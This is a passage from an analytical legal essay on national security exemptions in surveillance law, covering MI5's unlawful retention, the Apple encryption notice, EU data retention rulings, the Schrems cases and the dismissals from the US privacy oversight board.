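A more serious failure occurred at MI5, which kept intercepted material in computer systems where it could not ensure that staff deleted data on time or restricted access as the law required. In January 2023 the tribunal held that MI5 had broken the law from late 2014 until April 2019, and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries from late 2016. MI5 had not told the commissioners about the problem while they were approving its warrants, so for part of that period both approvals in the double lock were based on wrong information. MI5 eventually reported the matter itself, and the Commissioner then required improvements. The tribunal declared the conduct unlawful but did not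 quash the warrants, because doing so could damage national security.

Parliament nevertheless relaxed some of the rules after agencies complained that they needed a full warrant to keep datasets that anyone could download, including ones useful for training machine learning models. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. A judicial commissioner approves a category of such data for a year, and the agency can then add datasets to it without returning to the commissioner. The agencies' complaint was reasonable for public reference material. The procedure is harder to justify for data that is only technically public, such as old social media posts, because an agency official decides whether each new dataset fits the category.

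The 2024 Act also lets the government require companies to give notice before they change a service in ways that could reduce lawful access to data. A company that asks for a review of an order must not make such changes during the review.

### The order to Apple

Those provisions concern orders such as the technical capability notice, which requires a company to stay able to hand over data under a warrant. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission. Apple's optional iCloud feature, Advanced Data Protection, keeps encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read their files even under a warrant. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that the Home Secretary had served a notice on Apple. Apple then withdrew the feature for British users, as Martin (2026) recounts in *UK court confirms British government served Apple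 with secret encryption notice*.

The government argues that a judge can authorise the search of a criminal's home or car, and that online storage should be no different. Computer Weekly points out that the notice allows targeted access but not bulk interception. But a company can offer targeted access only if it can decrypt everyone's files, so a notice intended for investigations of a few suspects removed a security feature from every British customer. An attacker might also exploit the ability to decrypt those files. Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, warned in a February 2025 letter of "a serious vulnerability for cyber exploitation by adversarial actors".

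Apple challenged the notice, and the Home Secretary asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to keep even the existence of the hearing off its public list. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the tribunal called this a "truly extraordinary step" and refused. It also allowed publication of the parties' names. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had dropped its demand. The *Financial Times* then reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

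The government still would not say whether any notice existed. Its policy is to neither confirm nor deny such matters. It reasons that if it denied some reports, its silence about others would suggest they were true. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) ruled on the use of this policy in the Apple case and decided that the public could know that Apple had received a notice. According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorised briefings to the press, and noted that it had let Apple brief American officials. Anyone with a passing interest in the subject already knew about the notice.

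The tribunal reached this result under a deferential test. In 2025 it had said it had to accept the minister's view of the danger unless that view was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) attributes the outcome to how closely the judges examined the evidence. The Home Office told them it had investigated the leaks and identified no government source, but gave no details. It also produced no assessment that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm.

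The ruling does not decide whether the notice is lawful. The tribunal expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027, together with a claim by Privacy International, the campaign group Liberty and two individuals. Martin notes that the government can withdraw or settle a case to avoid revealing more.

### Certificates for personal data

A Home Secretary had lost an argument about the same policy 25 years earlier, in a case about a data protection certificate. The Data Protection Act 1998 gave people the right to ask an organisation what data it held about them. Section 28 let ministers sign national security certificates much like those under section 27 of the 2018 Act. In July 2000 the Home Secretary signed one that let MI5 give a non-committal reply to every such request.

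Norman Baker, a member of Parliament, received a letter, purportedly from an MI5 officer, suggesting that MI5 had collected data about him. He asked MI5, received the standard reply, and appealed. According to CASCAIDr's note on *Baker v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2017), the Home Secretary argued that such replies were necessary to safeguard national security. If MI5 told everyone it wasn't watching that it held no data on them, anyone who didn't get that answer could infer that they were being watched.

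The appeal panel quashed the certificate on 1 October 2001. The certificate excused MI5 from ever considering whether answering a particular person would do harm, and the panel found no reasonable grounds for an exemption that wide, though it did not reject the policy itself. As in the Apple case, the government lost because it relied on a general policy when the judges wanted reasons specific to the request.

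Baker's victory changed the procedure more than the outcome. The next Home Secretary, David Blunkett, signed a new certificate in December 2001 and told Parliament that it took account of the panel's comments (Hansard, 2001). He also placed the certificate and the public reasons for it in the parliamentary library. In April 2002 MI5 released some data to Baker, but used the new certificate to avoid confirming or denying that it held anything else.

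Certificates could obstruct the regulator as well as the public. In 2003 the Information Commissioner wanted information from the Home Office to assess how it had handled personal data. The Commissioner's letter, quoted in *Secretary of State for Home Department v The Information Tribunal*, listed a ministerial certificate first among the department's options.

The Data Protection Act 2018 kept certificates but required ministers to send copies to the Commissioner, who publishes a list of them, making it easier to appeal. Part 3 of the Act set rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies, while Part 4 set separate rules for the intelligence services. Under Part 3, a police force could restrict particular rights, such as a person's right to see their data, on national security grounds, but only as far as was necessary and proportionate.

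The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave law enforcement bodies a general national security exemption from most of Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, including most of the data protection principles, where it is needed to safeguard national security. It also lets the Home Secretary designate a police force or similar body to process data jointly with an intelligence service under Part 4 of the 2018 Act, which has lighter rules. For example, Part 4 requires a body to consider how a new kind of processing will affect people's rights, but not to carry out the formal impact assessment that Part 3 requires for high-risk processing.

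Ministers wanted the change because counter-terrorism police and MI5 work on the same cases, and having two sets of rules for one shared database causes delay and confusion. The Act limits the power somewhat. The Home Secretary must believe the designation is necessary for national security and must consult the Commissioner before making it, and it expires after five years at most. The Commissioner publishes a record of designations, and people directly affected can appeal. But someone whose police data enters a joint database may never be told, whereas Baker could appeal because MI5 had sent a refusal.

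## European data retention: when the EU's top court refused to stay out

When a British tribunal asked the EU's Court of Justice about section 94 in 2017, the Court had already annulled one data retention law and ruled against two more. Under data retention, a government orders phone and internet companies to keep their customers' communications data, usually for months or years, so that police or intelligence officers can consult it later. The Court distinguishes traffic data (such as who called whom and for how long) from location data (where a phone was) and identity data (the name linked to a number).

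### The Court annuls the EU's own law

The EU itself had made retention compulsory. After bombings in Madrid and London, it passed the Data Retention Directive of 2006 to help investigate serious crime. According to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*, companies had to keep data for between six months and two years, covering the source, destination, time and length of every communication and the location of mobile phones.

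An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the national laws that implemented the directive. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice annulled the directive itself. The judges accepted that the data could help solve serious crimes. But the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. The judges also thought storing this data was likely to make people feel constantly watched by the state.

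The judgment removed the EU duty to retain data but left national retention laws in place, and several governments kept theirs. The day after the ruling, the Swedish phone company Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop retaining data, and the regulator ordered it to resume. In July 2014, three months after the ruling, the British Parliament rushed through a replacement law, and the MP Tom Watson and others challenged it. The Court decided both cases together in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016). It held that a state may not order the retention of everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime, but may order retention limited to, for example, certain people or places.

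### What the state does itself and what it orders companies to do

Both cases concerned crime, so they did not settle whether EU law also applied to data retention for national security. The ePrivacy Directive excludes activities concerning State security, but it also contains a derogation that allows necessary and proportionate limits on privacy to protect State security. In the section 94 case, Britain and several other states relied on the exclusion. They argued that intelligence work was a core state function for which the EU treaties made them solely responsible, and that a directive on telecom services could not regulate it.

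The Court rejected this argument on 6 October 2020, in *Privacy International* and in *La Quadrature du Net*, which combined French and Belgian cases. It held that the exclusion covers only what the state does itself. When a government orders a private phone company to store records or hand them over, the company is processing its customers' data, and the directive regulates that processing whatever the government's reason for the order. The Court also pointed out that the derogation lists national security among the grounds for restricting privacy, which would make no sense if every national security measure already fell outside the directive.

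If an intelligence service taps a cable with its own equipment and staff, the ePrivacy Directive does not apply, and the people whose messages the service collects must rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. If the service instead orders the cable's owner to copy the traffic and send it over, the order falls under EU law and must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, even though both methods could produce the same data.

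The boundary therefore depends on the EU's power over businesses, not on how much a measure intrudes on privacy. A state can avoid the directive by collecting the data itself, but this is often impractical because records of past calls exist only in the companies' systems.

The Court had left governments more freedom in 2006, when it held that the EU's 1995 data protection directive did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to American authorities. In 2020 it explained that the directive had excluded processing for State security without distinguishing between public and private bodies. It added that the directive's replacement, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does cover private parties that process data for national security. This extended the distinction between public and private bodies well beyond telecoms.

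### When a security threat permits general retention

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court rejected governments' argument about scope but made an important concession by ranking national security as the top reason for keeping data, above serious crime and public security. It defined national security as the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing acts that could gravely undermine a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social order, especially those that directly threaten society, the population or the state, such as terrorism.

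Public security covers less extreme dangers than national security, including serious unrest. The Court distinguishes the two by the nature and gravity of the threat. A riot that closes a city centre would normally threaten only public security, whereas a campaign of attacks meant to bring down the government would threaten national security. Many cases fall between these, and the national government decides first how to classify them.

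A government can order the retention of everyone's traffic and location data only if it has "sufficiently solid grounds" to believe it faces a serious threat to national security. The threat must be genuine, and either present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit. The government can renew it if the threat continues, but retention must not become systematic. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to check that the threat exists and that the government has met the conditions.

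The same day, the Court held in *Privacy International* that a state may not make companies hand over everyone's traffic and location data to its intelligence agencies, even for national security. British ministers had required this under section 94. Such transfers go further than general retention, which leaves the records with the companies until an agency has a reason to ask for particular ones.

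The Court also regulated how the data is analysed. National security is the only purpose for which a state may require companies to run automated searches through all their traffic and location data. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a European Parliament briefing (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), lists the conditions, including a time limit and published general information about the analysis. The search criteria must be specific, reliable and fixed in advance, which excludes self-learning models, and a person must check every positive result.

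| Purpose | What a state may order companies to keep |
|---|---|
| Serious threat to national security | Everyone's traffic and location data, for a limited but renewable period |
| Serious crime | Everyone's identity data and, for a limited period, the IP addresses from which they connect; other traffic and location data only for selected people, places or similar groups |
| Other crime | Everyone's identity data; since 2024, also IP addresses, if companies keep them strictly separate from other data |

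This ranking gave governments a reason to describe crime as a national security matter. In a 2022 case brought by Graham Dwyer, whom an Irish jury had convicted of murder partly on phone records, the European Commission suggested treating especially serious crime like a security threat. The Court refused, and also rejected Denmark's argument that police should be able to use records companies kept for national security, because such use would defeat the ban on general retention for fighting crime. Irish courts nevertheless upheld Dwyer's conviction.

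### The same strict reading in other laws

In two other cases, governments or public bodies relied on national security to avoid laws unrelated to phone records. One, *B.K. v Republika Slovenija* (2021), concerned a Slovenian soldier who wanted overtime pay for guard duty. The Court held that the EU's Working Time Directive does not exclude the armed forces as a whole, but does exclude actual military operations, initial and operational training, and work that armed forces could not organise in shifts without harming those operations. Routine guard duty in peacetime might therefore be covered, so the Slovenian court had to examine what the soldier had actually been doing.

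The other case, C-33/22 (2024), began when an Austrian parliamentary committee investigated alleged political influence over the country's domestic intelligence agency. Parliament published the full name of a police officer who had testified and asked for anonymity. The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, such as those meant to safeguard national security. The Court read this exclusion strictly and held that the GDPR applied, even though the inquiry concerned an intelligence agency, because the committee was scrutinising the government, not protecting national security. If publishing a name would endanger security, Austria could use the GDPR's derogation to pass a law restricting the relevant rights.

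In both cases the Court looked at the activity rather than the institution or its general field. This approach protects ordinary rights inside security institutions, such as a soldier's pay or a witness's privacy. It gives little protection where the core work of an intelligence service is concerned, because that work remains excluded when the service does it itself.

### How France kept general retention

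France had required companies to keep everyone's data for both intelligence and criminal investigations. Campaign groups and a telecom operator challenged the rules before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice in 2018. The Conseil d'État suggested in its questions that general retention might be justified by the right to security in the EU Charter and by member states' sole responsibility for national security.

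After the 2020 ruling, the French government asked the Conseil d'État to declare that the EU's judges had exceeded their powers. The court refused, according to its *Connection data* (2021), but said it would not apply EU law where doing so would endanger constitutional requirements, such as the fight against terrorism, that EU law did not protect equally well. It satisfied both EU law and the constitution by finding that the threat to France was serious enough to justify general retention for national security, so the companies could keep storing the data. The government had to reassess the threat regularly and could no longer order general retention to fight crime, except for less sensitive data such as identities and IP addresses.

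The police did not lose much by this. EU law lets investigators order a company to preserve a particular person's existing records, which is known as a "quick freeze". The Conseil d'État held that they could use quick freezes on data that companies were keeping for national security. So a detective investigating a robbery could obtain a suspect's old phone records, even though the state could not have ordered companies to keep them for such investigations.

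The French judges did this for a practical reason. They considered targeted retention unworkable because nobody can know in advance who will commit a crime or where. This is a serious objection to the Court of Justice's ban on general retention for fighting crime, particularly for crimes by people with no record, but the French solution largely avoids that ban. The 2022 ruling in Dwyer's case rejected the use of data retained for national security to investigate crime, and Mildebrath and González Vidal point to continuing doubts about whether the French method is lawful.

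One part of the judgment did strengthen oversight. French intelligence services needed an opinion from an independent commission before they could use the data, but the prime minister could ignore it. The Conseil d'État ordered the government to make the review binding within six months. No prime minister had ever overruled a negative opinion on access to this data, so the change did more to constrain future governments than to restrict current practice. *about:intel*, a forum on surveillance policy, published an assessment accusing the judges of deliberately misreading the EU ruling so that police and intelligence services could keep their existing practices.

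A French law of July 2021 then allowed the prime minister to order general retention for up to a year at a time. The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021* (2021) ordered it because of a "serious and current threat", and the Premier ministre's *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022* (2022) ordered it again for the same reason when the first order ran out.

The telecom companies Free and Free Mobile, and two individuals, challenged the second order. The Conseil d'État (2023) upheld it and ruled that the government could renew without showing a new or different threat. The judges did examine evidence, citing eight terrorist attacks since 2020 and ten that the authorities had foiled, as well as espionage, cyberattacks and the growing activity of radical groups on the far left and far right.

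This was a fuller review than the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* obtained, and the government had to defend its order in public. But some of the listed dangers, such as threats to public order from radical groups, look closer to public security than to national security as the EU court defines it. The judges assessed the threats together, so they did not have to decide which would have been enough alone. A large European country could probably compile a similar list in any year. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite the researcher L. M. Landerer, who notes that the public prosecutor has continuously affirmed such a threat since 1994, which makes general retention the rule rather than the exception.

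The Court of Justice is partly responsible for this. It allowed renewals because threats can persist and prohibited systematic retention, but did not specify how many renewals would make retention systematic. The digital rights group EDRi warned in *France’s highest court validates mass surveillance in the long term* that other states could follow the French example. Ireland also makes general retention of phone and internet records depend on national security, but requires a High Court order lasting at most 12 months. An Irish judge therefore has to approve retention before it begins, whereas a French judge considers it only if someone challenges the prime minister's order.

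### What changed in other countries

The rulings had a larger effect elsewhere. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that Austria, Romania, Slovenia and the Netherlands have no general retention duty for criminal investigations. Police there rely on records that companies keep for their own business or preserve on request. Germany has had no mandatory retention in force since 2010, when its constitutional court struck down the national law, so the EU court's rulings are only part of the explanation. The EU's police and judicial cooperation agencies, Europol and Eurojust, complain that companies routinely delete traffic data before investigators ask for it. Their complaints suggest that general retention did not simply continue everywhere under another name.

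Other states changed little or adapted the wording of their laws. Italy allows access to phone and internet traffic data for up to six years in investigations of terrorism and organised crime. Poland still requires 12 months' retention and does not limit access to cases of serious crime. Campaigners there have helped customers demand that the four largest telecom companies delete the data, according to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*. Belgium and Denmark passed laws on targeted retention, but EDRi considers them general retention under another name. The Court of Justice allows targeting by area, for instance where crime is above average, so a low enough threshold could cover most of a country.

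The rulings restricted police more than intelligence agencies. Several countries stopped requiring companies to store everyone's data to fight crime. Intelligence agencies lost the right to receive everyone's data in bulk from companies, but a country that declared a threat to national security, and could show it was serious, could still require companies to store the data.

It is hard to say how much these changes have hindered investigators. In a 2020 study for the Commission, police and prosecutors could not give reliable figures on how often retained data had decided a case. National figures gathered by 2011 suggested that about 90 per cent of the data police requested was no more than six months old when they first asked for it, which makes Italy's six years difficult to defend as a general rule. Mildebrath and González Vidal also describe a 2026 academic study of 11 EU countries between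 2000 and 2019, which found that crime fell, but only a year or more after a country introduced retention.

The drop in crime apparently came from deterrence rather than more arrests and prosecutions. This supports governments' case for retention, since fewer crimes are a real benefit. But retention can deter people only if they believe the state may be watching them, and the Court had named that feeling as one of the harms in 2014. The study measured overall crime, so it cannot show whether retention prevents terrorism or espionage.

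### The 2024 ruling on IP addresses

The Court relaxed its position in a case about illegal downloads. Copyright owners gave a French anti-piracy agency the IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, of people they had found sharing films and music. The agency asked internet providers for the names behind the addresses and sent warnings. In 2020 the Court had allowed general retention of IP addresses only to fight serious crime or for more important aims, because an address can reveal which websites a person visits.

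On 30 April 2024, in a second case brought by La Quadrature du Net, the full Court allowed general retention of IP addresses for ordinary offences too. The state must require providers to keep IP addresses, identities and other data in "watertight" separation, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's life. An independent body must also approve access before France's anti-piracy agency links the same person to pirated material for a third time. French rules did not require this approval, and the Conseil d'État later ordered the government to revise them, according to its *Protection des droits d'auteur contre le piratage*.

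Supporters of the ruling can point out that an IP address may be the only way to identify someone who commits a crime online. Critics think the Court trusted the technical separation too much. The scholar M. Rojszczak, for example, argues that the Court underestimated how well authorities can combine data and draw conclusions from it.

A pending Belgian case could extend the 2024 reasoning much further. Belgium's constitutional court annulled parts of a 2016 retention law after the 2020 ruling, and Belgium passed a new one in 2022. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, concluded that several of the new rules were also unlawful. The law covered a very broad range of data without properly separating it, and let providers decide in some circumstances what to keep and for how long. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's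 *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Szpunar also proposed allowing general retention of all traffic and location data for any purpose listed in the ePrivacy Directive. States would have to keep the data in watertight separation and retain only what is strictly necessary.

If the judges agree with the advocate general, governments would have much less need to claim a national security threat. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had already warned against applying the 2024 reasoning to data that reveals more than an IP address. Location data is the hardest case because a year of one phone's movements shows where its owner sleeps and works, even without other records. The advocate general's opinion is not binding, and the Court had not yet ruled when it was published.

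### Governments try to rewrite the exclusion

Governments also tried to change the law that the Court was interpreting. In 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the directive. In February 2021, four months after the Court's rulings, the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position. That text excluded national security and defence activities "regardless of who is carrying out those activities", including private companies acting at a public authority's request. This would have removed the distinction the Court had relied on, at least from that law. The AI Act's exclusion has similar wording, and lawyers disagree over whether it is compatible with the Court's case law.

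The exclusion became a major obstacle in negotiations with the European Parliament, and the Commission eventually withdrew the proposal, so the old directive and the Court's interpretation of it remained in force. But according to heise online's *Data Retention*, the Commission plans to abolish the directive and move parts of it into other laws, which would give governments another opportunity to change the wording.

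In a 2025 survey, the 15 EU member states that replied agreed that national security should stay outside EU law and considered targeted retention insufficient. Most states also support new EU rules on retention for criminal investigations. The Commission had planned to finish an impact assessment in early 2026 and possibly propose a law by mid-year. By July it had published neither, and González Vidal and Mildebrath thought the prospects had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

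Even if a directive successfully excluded national security, the Court might still be able to review data retention laws. A duty to retain data makes it more expensive for a telecom company to offer services in another EU country, and the EU treaties protect the freedom to do so. Several legal scholars argue that a state would have to justify this restriction and respect the Charter in doing so, although Ewer and Thienel disagree. To remove that freedom, member states would have to amend the treaties, not just a directive, and all of them would have to agree.

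The European Convention on Human Rights would also still apply. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Slovenia had violated the rights of a judge whose phone records investigators had used in a bribery case, because the law had required companies to keep everyone's data. The court also wrote that it had "no doubt" such records could be of considerable importance to the police, although nobody had shown this with empirical data.

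## Transatlantic data transfers: European courts judge American surveillance law

Europeans have little chance of winning in American courts when American agencies collect their messages, because the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners abroad and few people can prove that an agency watched them. They have had more success in European courts, challenging companies' transfers of their data to the United States.

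The EU restricts exports of personal data because a company could otherwise escape EU privacy law by moving its servers. The easiest way to export data lawfully is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data adequately. Companies can then send data there much as they would to another EU country. Without such a decision, they usually rely on standard contractual clauses, Commission-approved terms in which the recipient promises to protect the data.

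The Commission has adopted three adequacy decisions for the United States. Each covers only American companies that join a scheme and promise to follow its privacy rules. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the first two, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because American surveillance fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). The third, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023.

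### Schrems I

Safe Harbor had its own national security exemption, which let a company depart from the scheme's privacy principles "to the extent necessary" to meet national security requirements. Nobody had to check what was necessary, although the wording resembles that of a derogation. A company had to hand over data if American law required it, whatever the company had promised in Europe.

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator in June 2013, shortly after the first Snowden leaks. Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending European users' data to the United States, and Schrems argued that the NSA could obtain it there. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had declared Safe Harbor adequate. Schrems challenged the refusal, and the Irish High Court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

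In October 2015 the Court held that regulators must examine such complaints, although only the Court itself can annul a Commission decision. It then annulled the decision at issue, holding that "adequate" protection means protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's and that the Commission had never established whether American law limited the state's access to the data. The Court added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, and that a system without any legal remedy violates the essence of the right to judicial protection.

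Shortly before the judgment, the US government protested that it did not spy on Europeans indiscriminately. It had a point, because analysts choose Section 702 targets one by one and the Court did not examine how they do so. But the Commission had not examined this either before declaring Safe Harbor adequate, and the Court annulled its decision mainly for that reason.

### Schrems II

The Commission's next decision, Privacy Shield, relied heavily on Presidential Policy Directive 28, which President Obama had issued in January 2014 in response to the Snowden leaks. The directive required American agencies to protect foreigners' personal information too, for example by keeping it no longer than comparable information about Americans. It let them use data collected in bulk for only six purposes: countering espionage, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, cyber threats, threats to American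 or allied forces, and transnational crime. It did not stop them from collecting data in bulk, and foreigners could not enforce it in court. The State Department added an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints.

Schrems revised the complaint against Facebook, which now relied on standard contractual clauses, and the case returned to the Court of Justice. One question was whether EU law applied, since the GDPR excludes national security activities. The Court held in July 2020 that a commercial transfer between two companies remains subject to the GDPR even if a foreign intelligence agency may later read the data. Three months later it used similar reasoning against European governments in *Privacy International*.

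This time the judges did examine American law. They found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary, because the surveillance court approved yearly programmes and not individual targets. The other main basis for surveillance was Executive Order 12333, a presidential order under which agencies collect data abroad without judicial review. Obama's directive allowed them to do this in bulk, for instance from undersea cables carrying data to America. The ombudsperson did not make up for these gaps, because the office reported to the Secretary of State and could not issue binding decisions to the intelligence agencies. The Court therefore annulled Privacy Shield.

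### Why companies bore the consequence

The Court of Justice has no authority over the NSA, but it can annul the Commission's decisions and interpret the law that binds companies in Europe. In Schrems II it upheld the standard contractual clauses on the condition that each exporter checks whether the recipient can comply with them under local law, and stops the transfer if not. A European retailer with an American cloud provider therefore had to assess American surveillance law itself, after the Court had annulled two Commission decisions approving transfers to the United States. Encryption helps if the keys stay in Europe and the provider only stores the data, but not if the provider has to read the data to do its job.

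In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing its transfers and ordered it to suspend them. The new adequacy decision took effect in July, before the suspension deadline. Changing its contracts would not have solved the problem, because Meta could not refuse a lawful American surveillance order.

Holding companies responsible for a law they cannot change seems unfair, but it gives the EU leverage. American technology companies want access to the European market and can lobby Washington for the concessions they need to keep it. Obama's directive came before both judgments, so it was more likely a response to the Snowden leaks than to European courts. But the 2022 concessions addressed the defects that the Court had found in Schrems II.

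### Executive Order 14086

President Biden signed Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. It adopts two terms from European law, requiring signals intelligence to be "necessary" for an approved intelligence priority and "proportionate" to it. The order lists twelve legitimate objectives, including assessing foreign governments, countering terrorism, protecting elections, and understanding global threats such as climate change and disease. It prohibits surveillance meant to suppress dissent, to disadvantage people because of their race or religion, or to give American companies a commercial advantage. Agencies may collect in bulk only if they cannot reasonably get the information by targeted means, and they may use the results only for six purposes, which are similar to those set in 2014.

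The twelve objectives exclude little that an intelligence agency would want to do, so the tests of necessity and proportionality matter more. But these terms may not mean the same in the United States as at the European Court of Justice, because the new review court's rules require its judges to interpret the order solely under American law. The President can also add objectives, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

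The order also created a new way to complain:

1. A European complains to the data protection authority at home, which forwards the complaint to the United States. Complainants do not have to show that anyone spied on them, which is what defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*.
2. The civil liberties protection officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates, with access to secret files, and can order an agency to correct a violation, for instance by deleting data.
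3. The complainant or the agency can then apply to the Data Protection Review Court, where three judges hear the case. The Attorney General appoints the judges for renewable four-year terms, from outside the government. A lawyer with a security clearance, the special advocate, argues for the complainant's interests but may not tell the complainant what is in the files.
4. The judges' decision binds the intelligence agencies. The complainant receives a standard statement that the review either found no violation or led to an order for "appropriate remediation".

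The statement does not reveal which of the two happened or whether there was any surveillance, so someone who wins at the Data Protection Review Court may never know it. MI5 gave Norman Baker a similar non-answer, also to avoid alerting the people it was watching. But Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal tells complainants when they win and publishes many of its rulings.

Critics also question whether the Data Protection Review Court is a court. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, objects in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that it belongs to the Justice Department and that its independence depends on an order that a president can change at any time. The Biden administration chose this design because an ordinary federal court could not hear people who cannot prove an injury, and Congress had not passed a law that would meet the EU's demands. The judges can bind the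 intelligence agencies, but only while the order remains in force.

President Trump had not withdrawn Biden's order on surveillance when noyb wrote in June 2026, although he had revoked Biden's order on civilian AI soon after taking office. Withdrawing the surveillance order would have hurt American companies, which suggests that the EU still had leverage over a president who had no part in the deal. The United States is also a party to the current court case over the data transfer framework, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025).

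### The oversight board loses its members

Biden's order also asked an existing watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, to review the agencies' new procedures and to check every year how the complaints system was working. Congress had created the board on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office (2025). Its five members come from both parties, and the Senate confirms them for staggered six-year terms. They can read secret files but cannot give agencies orders.

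The board's influence therefore depends on its reports. In January 2014 it examined the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records. It found that the records had made no concrete difference to investigations, and a majority of three to two concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. A federal appeals court reached the same legal conclusion in 2015. In July 2014, however, the board judged the core of the Section 702 programme lawful and valuable.

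In January 2025 the White House asked the board's three Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc, Edward Felten and Sharon Bradford Franklin, to resign, and then dismissed them without giving a reason. This left the board with one member, a Republican, which was too few to make formal decisions, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States*. LeBlanc and Felten sued.

The statute does not expressly protect members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board from dismissal. An earlier version let them serve at the President's "pleasure", but Congress removed that phrase when it made the board an independent agency in 2007. In May 2025 a federal district judge inferred from the board's structure and function that the President needed a reason to dismiss a member. According to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025), the Justice Department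 argued on appeal that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted to protect members.

The D.C. Circuit (2025) kept the two members out of office during the appeal. It followed a Supreme Court ruling that letting a dismissed officer keep exercising executive power harms the government more than being unable to work harms the officer. In October 2025, the D.C. Circuit put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

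That case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six to three that the President may dismiss the FTC's commissioners without cause, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it. An agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them.

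The oversight board does none of these things, so its members can argue that *Slaughter* does not cover them. But the old exception for expert bodies with little executive power came from the precedent that the Court has now overruled, and the members must still persuade the appeals court that the statute protects them. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged that court in mid-November 2026 to rule in their favour. Days later, a D.C. Circuit panel heard arguments on what *Slaughter* means for two small government boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026).

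The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by requiring a minimum number of members before an agency can act. This makes sense for a regulator, because the Senate could stop a president from running the agency alone by refusing to confirm new members. But the same rule can give a president more power over a watchdog, because a president who dislikes its reports can stop them by dismissing members until too few remain. Wyden's office warned of this in the board's case.

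### Slaughter and the data deal

The ruling also bears directly on the Data Privacy Framework, because the FTC enforces the promises that American companies make under it. EU law requires independent supervision of data protection, and noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision. Schrems called on the Commission to withdraw the decision, saying that the United States no longer had any independent authorities. That claim goes too far, since the Supreme Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day. But the EU's own privacy regulators also asked the Commission in July to review the framework.

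American and European officials answered the critics at a conference in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises, and that few complaints would reach it because companies, independent dispute bodies and arbitrators deal with them first. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the deal, not government access to data.

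Klingvall is right about the ruling itself, but the ruling's reasoning could also affect the Data Protection Review Court. The Supreme Court left open whether the President can directly dismiss officials appointed by a department head. The review court's judges might count as such officials, because the Attorney General appoints them. Under the current rules, the Attorney General can dismiss them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. If the President could dismiss them at will, those rules would protect them much less, even if the executive order stayed in force.

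### Latombe

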